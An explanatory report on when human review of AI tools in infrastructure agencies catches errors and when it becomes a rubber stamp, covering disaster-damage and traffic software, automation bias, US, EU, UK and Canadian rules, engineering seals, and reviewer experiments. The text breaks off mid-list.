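# Human review of AI decisions in public infrastructure agencies: where it adds safety and where it becomes a rubber stamp

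## What human review means in an infrastructure agency

Human review means that a person examines an AI system's output on a particular case and can change or reject it. Public agencies that run roads, water systems, permit offices and disaster recovery often promise such a check, usually in a single line of policy. A review point is the step in the process where the check happens. Review is a rubber stamp when reviewers approve nearly everything and catch few of the errors they are there to catch, but the signature in the file looks the same as one from an effective review.

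*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes how researchers ran a damage model on state drone teams' photographs of houses in rural Florida during Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. Agencies had ordered the flights for their own operational needs, not for the model, according to *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use* (2025). The model sorted each pixel inside a house's outline into one of five damage classes, totalled the pixels and gave the building one label, such as "minor damage". Someone on the research team inspected the label before it went out. Emergency managers then received the labels as a file for their mapping software and used the map to decide where to send help.

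The checker approves the label, and the manager takes the official action. The checker knows the photograph and the model's weaknesses, and the manager knows the county, but neither has seen the house in person. Manzini and colleagues point out that labels made from images do not always agree with assessments made on the ground, so a checker can approve a label that matches the photograph but is wrong about the house. Checkers are also under time pressure. The model labeled 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, while a checker who spent half a minute on each would need about three and a half hours.

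Transport departments, water and sewer utilities, permitting offices and emergency managers mostly review the output of three kinds of tool. Image classifiers label pictures, for example as showing a crack in a bridge deck. Risk rankings order a list, such as water mains by how likely they are to burst. Language models read or draft documents, for example to extract the dimensions from a building application or write the first version of a refusal letter. The difficulty of review depends on the tool. A person can often check a label against its picture at a glance. A rank is harder to check because it depends on the rest of the list, and it may take years to see whether a pipe bursts. When a language model summarizes a document, the worst error may be something it left out, and to find that the reviewer has to read the original, which is the work the agency hoped to save.

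### Four arrangements

In the Florida case, a person approved each output before anyone acted on it. Most people picture this arrangement when an agency promises human review, but it is one of four common ones.

In another, a person monitors a running system and can step in. On Interstate 24 near Nashville, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, describe software that sets the speed limit on 67 overhead signs and updates each one every 30 seconds. Over six months it made about 34 million decisions, roughly two a second, so nobody could have approved them one at a time. Operators in the traffic management centre watch the corridor, log incidents and can cap the limit on a stretch of road, for construction work for instance. Fixed software rules do the routine correcting. The operators are also slower to hear of trouble than the software is: their database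 recorded an unexpected jam more than nine minutes after it began, on average, while the controllers reacted in under one. (A log entry may lag behind what an operator already knows, so the true gap could be smaller.)

A person can also audit a sample of decisions afterwards. A water utility might let software grade its sewer videos, act on those grades, and have an engineer re-grade a hundred segments a month. The engineer will catch few of the misgraded pipes, but the utility will learn how often the software errs and in which direction, and someone can then adjust it. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (2025), from the research group behind the Florida system, made a similar check by comparing drone-based and satellite-based damage labels for the same 15,814 buildings across three hurricanes. People, not a model, had made those labels, but checking existing judgements against a second source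 also works for software.

The last arrangement is the appeal. The owner of the house labelled "minor damage" gets less help than she expected and asks an official to look again, offering her own photographs as evidence. According to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), people in the EU who are subject to certain fully automated decisions have the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. Appeals cover only the decisions that somebody contests, so they rarely catch mistakes in a person's favour and don't catch errors such as a misgraded sewer, which nobody appeals.

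Agencies and vendors tend to describe human review as "human in the loop" or "human on the loop", and they use both terms loosely. The European Commission defined "in the loop" as human intervention in every decision cycle, which it said is often "neither possible nor desirable", and "on the loop" as intervention during design plus monitoring of the system in operation. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test based on what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop, as a gate, if no decision comes out, and on the loop, as a switch, if the decision goes ahead anyway.

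| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Phrase that fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approves each output | No output goes out | In the loop |
| Monitors and can intervene | The output takes effect | On the loop |
| Audits a sample afterwards | Past outputs stand and future ones stay the same | On the loop, with a delay |
| Hears appeals | The decision stands | Disputed |

How to classify the official in the appeals row depends on the definition. By Baum and Laux's test, she is a switch, since the decision stands until she changes it. But *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the human in the loop as someone involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, which includes an appeals officer.

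The test is most useful on official descriptions. The U.S. Department of Transportation says the Tennessee software provides "recommended actions" to the traffic management centre, which sounds like a gate. But Zhang and colleagues report that the centre's own software checks the proposed speed limits against its constraints and posts them, so the person is a switch, at least for speed limits. The same is true in a permit office that gives its staff 24 hours to object before a letter goes out, because the letter goes out even if the reviewer is on holiday.

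Requiring a person to approve each decision isn't necessarily safer than giving them a way to stop the system. Baum and Laux note that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but doesn't oversee anything.

### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues, all law professors, identify nine roles that a rule might give the human, from correcting errors to protecting jobs, and they complain that policymakers rarely say which one they want. Four purposes matter most in an infrastructure agency.

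A reviewer's most obvious job is to catch errors, such as a "minor damage" label on a house that has lost its roof. Another is to apply judgement that the tool lacks, which can matter even when the output is correct. A house may have only minor damage, but if the electricity is out and someone there depends on a powered medical device, an official who knows this will move the address up the list. Crootof and colleagues call this situational correction. It requires information from outside the tool, so a reviewer who sees only the photograph and the label cannot make this correction, however careful she is.

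An agency may also want a named official or a licensed engineer to answer for the decision. Crootof and colleagues think that can be fair if the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final call. Without these, she becomes what the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang called a "liability sponge", someone blamed for a result she could not affect. Elish's related term, "moral crumple zone", refers to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. In this case, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and bought it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

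A hearing, by contrast, is for the person affected. The owner wants to describe the water in the crawl space, which no drone could photograph, and to hear the reasons for the decision.

A single review can serve one of these purposes and fail another. The Florida checkers could correct labels, but their review gave homeowners no chance to speak. An appeals officer may listen for an hour but have no way to find out whether the model was wrong. An engineer who signs three hundred bridge ratings in an afternoon takes responsibility for them but checks almost none.

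Human review meant to catch errors can reduce them and still miss many. The clearest figures come from unemployment benefits, not infrastructure. Michigan used an automated system to accuse claimants of fraud, and Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later found 93 percent of the accusations wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human reviewer had taken part. The two groups of cases may have differed to begin with, so human review may not explain the whole gap.

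### Misses, false alarms and the reviewer's habits

A tool that looks for defects can miss a real one or raise a false alarm by flagging something sound. Tuning it to find more defects usually produces more false alarms, so somebody has to choose a balance. The Nashville system correctly warned drivers of slow traffic 88.6 percent of the time, with a false warning rate of 1.6 percent.

The effect of those rates on a reviewer's work depends on the base rate, the share of cases that truly have the defect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a water utility runs 1,000 pipe segments through an image classifier and 20 of them have a serious defect, a base rate of 2 percent. The classifier finds 18 of the defects and misses 2. It also flags 49 of the 980 sound segments. The reviewer gets 67 flags, and nearly three in four are false alarms. The 2 missed defects are among the 933 segments that were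 not flagged.

Now say she looks only at the flags, rightly clears 40 of the false alarms and wrongly clears 3 of the real defects. Three measures describe her work:

- The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. Here it is 40 out of 51, or 78 percent.
- The false correction rate is the share of right outputs that she wrongly changes: 3 out of 949, or 0.3 percent.
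- The override rate is the share of all outputs that she changes, rightly or wrongly: 43 out of 1,000, or 4.3 percent.

These rates look respectable even though the review reduced the number of defects the utility knows about from the 18 the classifier found to 15. The review also avoided 40 needless excavations, which may be worthwhile but does not improve safety. Anyone judging a review by such rates needs separate figures for misses and false alarms.

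Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output, or the lack of one, despite other available evidence. It can lead a reviewer to make two kinds of error. In an error of commission, she acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a "minor damage" label when the photograph shows a collapsed wall. In an error of omission, she overlooks a problem because the tool did not flag it. The Florida deployments suggest how errors of omission may arise. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025), which covers a sister tool for roads, reports that practitioners inspected indications of damage at once but largely ignored the labels for clear roads. This is a sensible use of limited time after a hurricane, but they would probably miss a fallen tree on a road labeled clear.

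The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) concludes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions people make under this kind of influence.

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, and writers do not always distinguish the two. It is a decline in attention to a system that has worked well for a long time, so it sets in before the reviewer sees any particular output. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people discount a tool's advice, often after seeing it make a mistake, even when following it would give better results. The same reviewer can develop both in one shift, learning to dismiss flags after 49 false alarms and to stop checking unflagged items after the tool has correctly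 left 931 unflagged.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why people do this work badly, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates all of these tools. It covers process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but then leave him the tasks they could not work out how to automate, along with the job of watching the automation.

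People struggle to stay attentive when their job is to watch. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer can likewise click "approve" without noticing what the decision is.

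Stepping in is also hard because skills fade without use, and the operator gets the controls back when something has already gone wrong and he needs more skill than usual. What Bainbridge called the more serious irony is that the organisation asks the operator to check the computer's work, having installed the computer because it does the job better than he does. She wrote that he has "been given an impossible task", because if his judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear on what grounds he can overrule the computer.

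The half-hour limit concerns continuous watching, so it doesn't apply to a permit reviewer who works through a queue of files at her own pace. But the condition behind the limit, that very little happens, still applies when there are only 2 misses among 933 unflagged pipes. The "impossible task" is most serious where the tool outperforms the staff, but agencies often buy tools to handle volume instead. Drone teams at recent disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of imagery a day, according to Manzini and colleagues, more than the experts on the scene could interpret. A checker there may well judge any single house better than the model does, but she doesn't have time to check them all.

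Bainbridge also doubted the remedy of deliberately making rare computer failures more frequent, because she thought the operator would stop trusting the computer. Her warning applies to any agency that plants known mistakes in a queue to keep its reviewers alert, although reviewers who know about the planting have less reason to blame the tool.

Her worry about skill may matter most over a decade. The people monitoring automated systems in 1983 had once run the plant by hand, and the systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. An agency whose first reviewers are veteran bridge inspectors is in the same position. Its reviews may work well for years, until the people who learned to rate bridges without the software retire.

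## Checking what the law requires of the person

Before an agency designs a review, it has to know what the law requires of the reviewer. A rule may require a person to make the decision, or only to be able to step in, or only to hear complaints afterwards. An agency that confuses these duties can spend its reviewers' time on approvals that no law requires and still have nobody to hear an appeal.

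One project can come under several sets of rules at once, because each applies on different grounds. Whether the US federal memorandum on AI and the EU's AI Act apply depends mainly on what the tool is for. Data protection law applies when a decision concerns an identifiable person, so it can cover a decision about a homeowner's repair grant but not one about a sewer pipe. Engineering licence law applies when the work is engineering, whatever software helped to produce it.

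### The US federal memorandum

The main US rule is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent to executive agencies in April 2025. Officials usually call it M-25-21. It binds agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the Army Corps of Engineers, but not a state transport department or a city water utility. State and local agencies must follow state law and the Constitution's due process clause, which generally entitles people to notice and some chance to be heard when government takes away a benefit or property.

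OMB's strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, access to government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. An agency therefore has to consider both how much the decision matters and how much it depends on the AI's output.

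OMB presumes that AI is high-impact in fifteen categories of use. Three of them cover most of what infrastructure agencies do:

- safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, emergency services, and traffic control systems;
- the design, construction or testing of public infrastructure that would pose a significant safety risk if it failed;
- applications for critical federal services and benefits, decisions on them, and the detection of fraud.

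An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition. The memorandum does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, but it does cover simple statistical models, because OMB exempts no system for being too simple.

For high-impact AI the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the tool before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes.
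2. Complete an impact assessment, which an independent reviewer inside the agency examines and an official signs to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the tool in use, with periodic human review where feasible.
4. Train and assess the people who operate it.
5. Ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
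7. Take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

The fifth practice is the closest OMB comes to requiring human review, and it doesn't require a person to approve each output. A footnote gives the example of a safety mechanism that must act immediately to prevent harm, where waiting for human approval would not be practicable. The agency must still determine who oversees the mechanism and who is accountable for it. A federal agency could therefore run traffic software like Nashville's, with operators who can intervene but do not approve each speed limit. OMB also doesn't ask agencies to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, has criticised oversight policies in general for assuming that reviewers can catch errors.

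#### Waivers, pilots and a change of name

The chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular tool after finding in writing, based on a risk assessment of that tool, that following the practice would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer, but the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or switch off the tools that did not.

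FEMA must also follow the rules of its parent agency, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that a DHS directive in effect since September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, even its outright prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told her that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to FEMA. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center doubts that this will restrain an officer determined to find a justification.

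OMB does not appear to have amended M-25-21. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, treated it as binding in guidance of 27 August 2026. A month later President Trump ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the order left the legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that some agencies still said AI, so a search of federal policies or inventories for the rules on a tool may need both names.

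### Does human review take a tool out of the rules?

Agencies can use the words "principal basis" to argue that a tool is not high-impact and that the seven practices therefore do not apply. If an official always reviews the output, the agency can maintain that her judgement is the basis of the decision and the tool only informs it.

In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, accuses DHS of using this argument to keep immigration enforcement tools out of the high-impact category. One of Froude's examples is a border surveillance tower whose software alerts agents when it judges that an object in view is likely to be a person. In its public inventory, DHS describes the tower as not high-impact because "the AI merely alerts to the presence of an item". Froude answers that agents cannot scan the whole border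 themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

Froude is right that the presence of a reviewer does not settle whether a tool is high-impact. OMB wrote that a high-impact determination "is possible whether there is or is not human oversight". It also wrote "a principal basis", not "the principal basis", which suggests that a tool can qualify even if the official had other good reasons for the decision. But Froude also argues that nobody can independently review an output once they have seen it. If that were the legal test, almost any tool that informs an important decision would be high-impact. OMB clearly meant to leave some out, since it accepts in another footnote that AI can be part of such a decision without being a principal basis for it.

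OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) gives the most detailed official reading. It calls the inquiry "functional, not formal", meaning that an agency must identify what in fact justifies the decision. If an official independently reviews the underlying record, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result as her own, the AI output is generally not a principal basis for the decision. If officials in practice approve outputs without looking at the record, the output is a principal basis, "notwithstanding the nominal review step". Kupor would also treat a tool as high-impact if an official's written reasons for rejecting someone merely restate the tool's.

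This is OPM's opinion, formed in consultation with OMB but not an official OMB determination. It concerns job applicants, but it is easy to apply to a hypothetical FEMA case in which a model labels a house "minor damage" and an official refuses a repair grant. The label was probably not a principal basis for the refusal if she opened the photographs and the owner's documents and gave reasons drawn from them, but it was if the reason she gave was "model shows minor damage".

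The test is harder to pass for cases that nobody looks at. In the water utility example above, the reviewer examined 67 flagged pipe segments and left 933 alone. Even if she judged every flag independently, her only reason not to dig at the other 933 was that the tool hadn't flagged them. Kupor similarly argues that when software checks hiring files for missing documents, the absence of a flag must not replace a certification that an official is required to give. Froude's tower has the same weakness, since no agent reviews what the software ignored.

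Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, thinks even OPM's version exempts too many tools. He told Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, that a tool can significantly affect an outcome and still not be covered by the safeguards. Under OPM's guidance, for example, software may summarise and recommend candidates without being classed as high-impact.

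Agencies already use the exemption regularly. They disclosed about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They classed 12 percent as high-impact and put another 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not". Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, said many agencies had justified this by saying the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would instead ask whether the tool is part of the decision-making process at all, which she considers much easier to determine. Her test would cover many more tools, including some that hardly matter, but it would remove the incentive to describe a weak review as a strong one.

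Some of the paperwork has been incomplete. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that in July 2026 DHS reclassified a border identity app as not high-impact, gave no reason and removed the entries on how it managed the risks. DHS also moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status, although it had listed the tool as operational since September 2025. An incomplete inventory does not prove that the safeguards are missing, but outsiders have little other evidence.

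The exemption is also somewhat circular. An agency escapes the duties to test the tool and train its operators by asserting that its officials review the output properly, but without testing and training it has little way of knowing whether they do. Kupor treats this assertion as a factual claim that can turn out to be false, and his model form commits the agency to revisit its determination if an audit shows that the review does not work as documented. A federal agency that relies on human review to keep a tool out of the high-impact category therefore has a legal reason to measure its reviewers' catch rate, because the tool was high-impact all along if the review is a rubber stamp.

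### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates "high-risk" systems and divides the duty of oversight between two parties. Article 14 is addressed to the provider, who develops the system or has it developed. The provider must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
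- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it with a button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 sets duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a roads authority. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

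For infrastructure, the Act requires a capable person who can intervene, but that person need not approve every output. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 is still more demanding than OMB's fifth practice, because it lists what the overseer must be able to do. An agency can turn that list into test questions. For example, if a reviewer cannot name a kind of photograph on which the damage model often fails, the agency has probably not given her the training Article 26 requires.

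Whether the duties apply depends on the system's category. The Act's critical infrastructure category covers AI used as a "safety component" in managing and operating road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The EU narrowed that term in 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, a safety component must now be intended to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. Systems used solely for optimisation, efficiency or convenience do not count unless their failure would endanger people.

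Software that lowers speed limits to prevent pile-ups probably still falls in the Act's critical infrastructure category. A model that ranks water mains so that a utility can plan its budget may not. A model that rates damage to houses is not infrastructure software in the Act's sense, but it could be high-risk under the heading that covers public authorities' decisions on eligibility for essential assistance. The Act gives the people affected a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and it requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using such systems. It exempts the critical infrastructure category from both.

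The Act also has a version of the "principal basis" argument. A provider can document that a listed system is not high-risk because it does not materially influence decisions, for instance when it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people.

These duties are not yet in force. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the categories above, and they will apply to systems already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies those systems. According to Orrick, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them. A roads authority that signs a ten-year contract in 2026 should therefore ask the vendor for Article 14's features now.

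### When a score is itself the decision

EU data protection law already applies, and it comes closer to requiring a person to decide. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public agency will usually have to rely on the last exception.

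Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a human signature alone does not keep a decision from being "solely" automated. Regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding the article in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a bank with a score for a woman whom the bank then refused a loan. She asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score, and it declined to reveal the weights, which it considered a trade secret. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, and the German court that referred the case had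 found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the law, because the company that knew how the score worked would not have made a decision and the bank could not explain the score.

SCHUFA concerned private credit, but its reasoning fits disaster recovery well. If a contractor scores householders' grant claims and a county official almost always follows the score, the score could count as the decision, even if the official is diligent and signs every letter. The court gave no percentage for "strongly". A low override rate would be evidence of strong reliance but not proof, because officials would also seldom override a very accurate tool. They would have a better defence if the files showed what else they had considered.

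The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22, so an agency should check the version in force when it designs its review.

### The UK and Canada

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour). Ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

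The UK test resembles the one EU regulators use, but failing it has milder consequences. UK organisations may automate most significant decisions as long as they inform the person and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Having someone click "approve" does not exempt them from these safeguards. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A British council with too few staff to review every claim meaningfully can therefore often automate openly and assign its staff to appeals.

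Canada's federal government bases its requirements on the consequences of the decision. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that assist officials' judgement as well as those that replace it, so there is no dispute about whether a system's output was the principal basis for a decision. The department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four impact levels.

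| Level | Likely impact | Human role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may decide without direct human involvement |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The same |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | People intervene during the process, and a person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | The same |

The directive binds federal departments, not provinces or cities, but any agency can adopt its approach. This approach spares reviewers trivial cases and makes the department say in advance which decisions are serious. Its weakness is that "a person makes the final decision" specifies only who signs, so someone can meet the requirement without reviewing the decision carefully.

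### What an engineer's signature means

For bridges, dams and treatment plants, the engineer's seal may impose a stricter duty than any of these rules, none of which was written with the seal in mind. In the United States, states license professional engineers, and an engineer may generally seal only work over which she had "responsible charge", usually defined as direct control and personal supervision. The details vary by state.

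Responsible charge covers how the work was developed as well as the finished document. The National Society of Professional Engineers, a professional body without regulatory power, holds that reviewing drawings after someone else has prepared them is not enough if the engineer had no part in developing them. If a licensing board applied that position to software, checking a tool's result at the end, which is the most common form of human review, would not entitle the engineer to seal it.

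The society's ethics board considered a hypothetical case of this kind in 2024. An engineer had used AI drafting software to produce plans for groundwater infrastructure and had given them only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge, though it did not consider the software itself improper.

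An engineer who will sign AI-assisted work should therefore be involved before the tool produces any output. She should decide whether the tool suits the structure, choose or approve its inputs and assumptions, and set the checks its results must pass. She should be able to defend the conclusion without citing the tool, and to refuse to sign without justifying the delay. The engineer who signs three hundred bridge ratings in an afternoon can do none of this unless she had real control over how her staff and the software produced them.

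Certifying that a damaged bridge can carry traffic is almost certainly engineering, but some of an infrastructure agency's work, such as sorting drone photographs to show rescue teams where to go first, probably isn't. Federal bridge inspection rules also set their own qualifications for the people in charge. On highway projects with federal money, "responsible charge" has a second meaning. It refers to the public employee accountable for the project, who need not be an engineer.

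### A short procedure

An agency can work through these rules in the following order, ideally before it buys the tool.

1. **List the decisions.** For each one, write down who takes it and whom it affects. Include decisions that follow from the tool's silence, such as leaving an unflagged pipe in the ground.
2. **Read the law behind each decision.** If a statute, code or licensing rule reserves it to a particular official or engineer, that person must decide, whatever the AI rules allow.
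3. **Ask whether it significantly affects an individual.** If so, provide a way to appeal to someone with the power to change the result. In the EU, also provide a meaningful human decision or find a law that permits automation. In the UK, choose between meaningful involvement and the safeguards for automated decisions.
4. **Classify the tool.** Apply M-25-21, the AI Act or the Canadian directive where they bind the agency, and record the reasons and the date.
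5. **Test any exemption that depends on the reviewer.** Write down what she sees, how long she has and what she records. Until there is evidence that she catches errors, treat the tool as covered.
6. **Combine the duties.** A person who approves each case does not replace an appeal, and an appeal does not replace someone who can stop a faulty system.

Suppose a city in the EU has one model that finds defects in sewer videos and another that scores householders' claims for flood repairs. For the claims, the city needs either an official who really decides or a law that allows automation, and in both cases someone to hear objections. The AI Act will probably add duties for the claims model, starting at the end of 2027 or later. The sewer model makes no decisions about identifiable people, and the Act's reference to the "supply of water" may not cover sewers. Unless national engineering rules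 require more, the city may be free to review only a sample of the sewer model's output, even though a missed defect could cause a street to collapse.

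## What experiments show about people checking AI output

Most of the legal tests depend on whether the reviewer really judges the case, and experiments can show how often people manage to do so. Researchers have run hundreds of these experiments since 2020, but very few with people who run roads, pipes or permit offices. The evidence comes mainly from other settings, including a school board, a bank, a simulated courtroom and a child-welfare hotline, so it applies to an agency only as far as the tasks studied resemble the agency's own.

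### Officials and professionals who overrode the tool

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her performance. The researchers told about half the participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and the rest that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95 percent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to believe.

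| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences in the first two experiments are small enough to be chance. In the third, civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed human experts who gave the same advice, and the difference is too large to be chance. These civil servants worked for ministries, municipalities, the police and the regional water boards, among others, so they are the closest group to infrastructure staff in any of these studies.

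The civil servants also took the survey in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that took nationality into account, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. When the survey asked for an example of an algorithm in government, a third of the civil servants named the scandal. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap was smaller, 6.9 against 8.8 percent, and could be due to chance. The distrust among those who had known therefore probably came from the news.

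Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for one form of automation bias, following an algorithm more than an equivalent human expert, and found none. This does not show that officials avoid rubber-stamping, because the exercise had no right answer and so could not measure whether people catch errors. Participants who believed the 95 percent figure had a decent reason to follow the score, but hardly anyone followed it. Participants also made a single decision, with the contrary evidence in the next column of the same table, whereas a permit reviewer on her four-hundredth file has to look for it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think deference could grow as officials gain experience with tools that perform well.

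In the second experiment, some participants saw the lowest-scoring teacher with a Moroccan surname instead of a Dutch one. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 percent followed the score when she had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6 percent when she had a Dutch one. It made no clear difference whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants. The evidence that the surname mattered is weak, because the difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. The civil servants followed the score less often when she had a Moroccan surname (5.0 against 8.3 percent), perhaps because the scandal had put them on guard. Still, an agency that reviews repair claims should check whether its reviewers correct the tool equally often for different groups of claimants.

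Researchers at the European Commission tested whether professionals would correct a bias they knew about (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in hiring or banking in Italy and Germany and showed each 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicant they picked had done well.

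Some professionals decided without AI grades. Others saw grades from a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told them which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic model as often as the fair one, but not very often. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The grades still influenced their choices. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those with the generic model favoured men. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans.

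The professionals often disagreed with the model, but they did not focus their disagreement on its known fault. Most would have earned significantly more by following either model throughout. So much disagreement would still look like vigorous oversight in an agency's statistics. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for better guidance on when to override. I think the practical lesson is that reviewers need this guidance, which a warning alone does not provide.

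If a county knows that its model underrates damage to mobile homes, telling the checkers so may change little. Requiring them to open every photograph of a mobile home and rate the damage themselves gives them a specific task.

### Checking figures against a document

Checking a figure against a document is a fairer test of whether people catch errors than judging a prediction, because the right answer can be looked up at the time of the decision. It is also closer to what a permit office does. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table from a report, the AI's figure for a particular year and category of emissions, and the rules for what counted, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the AI's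 suggestions themselves, imitating errors that language models had made in earlier work.

Each participant checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven. Four of those seven came with a wrong figure and three with a right one. Participants judged about two thirds of them correctly, only somewhat better than the four out of seven (57 percent) that someone would get by rejecting every figure unread.

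How many errors people caught depended heavily on the kind of error:

- They caught 82 percent of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits.
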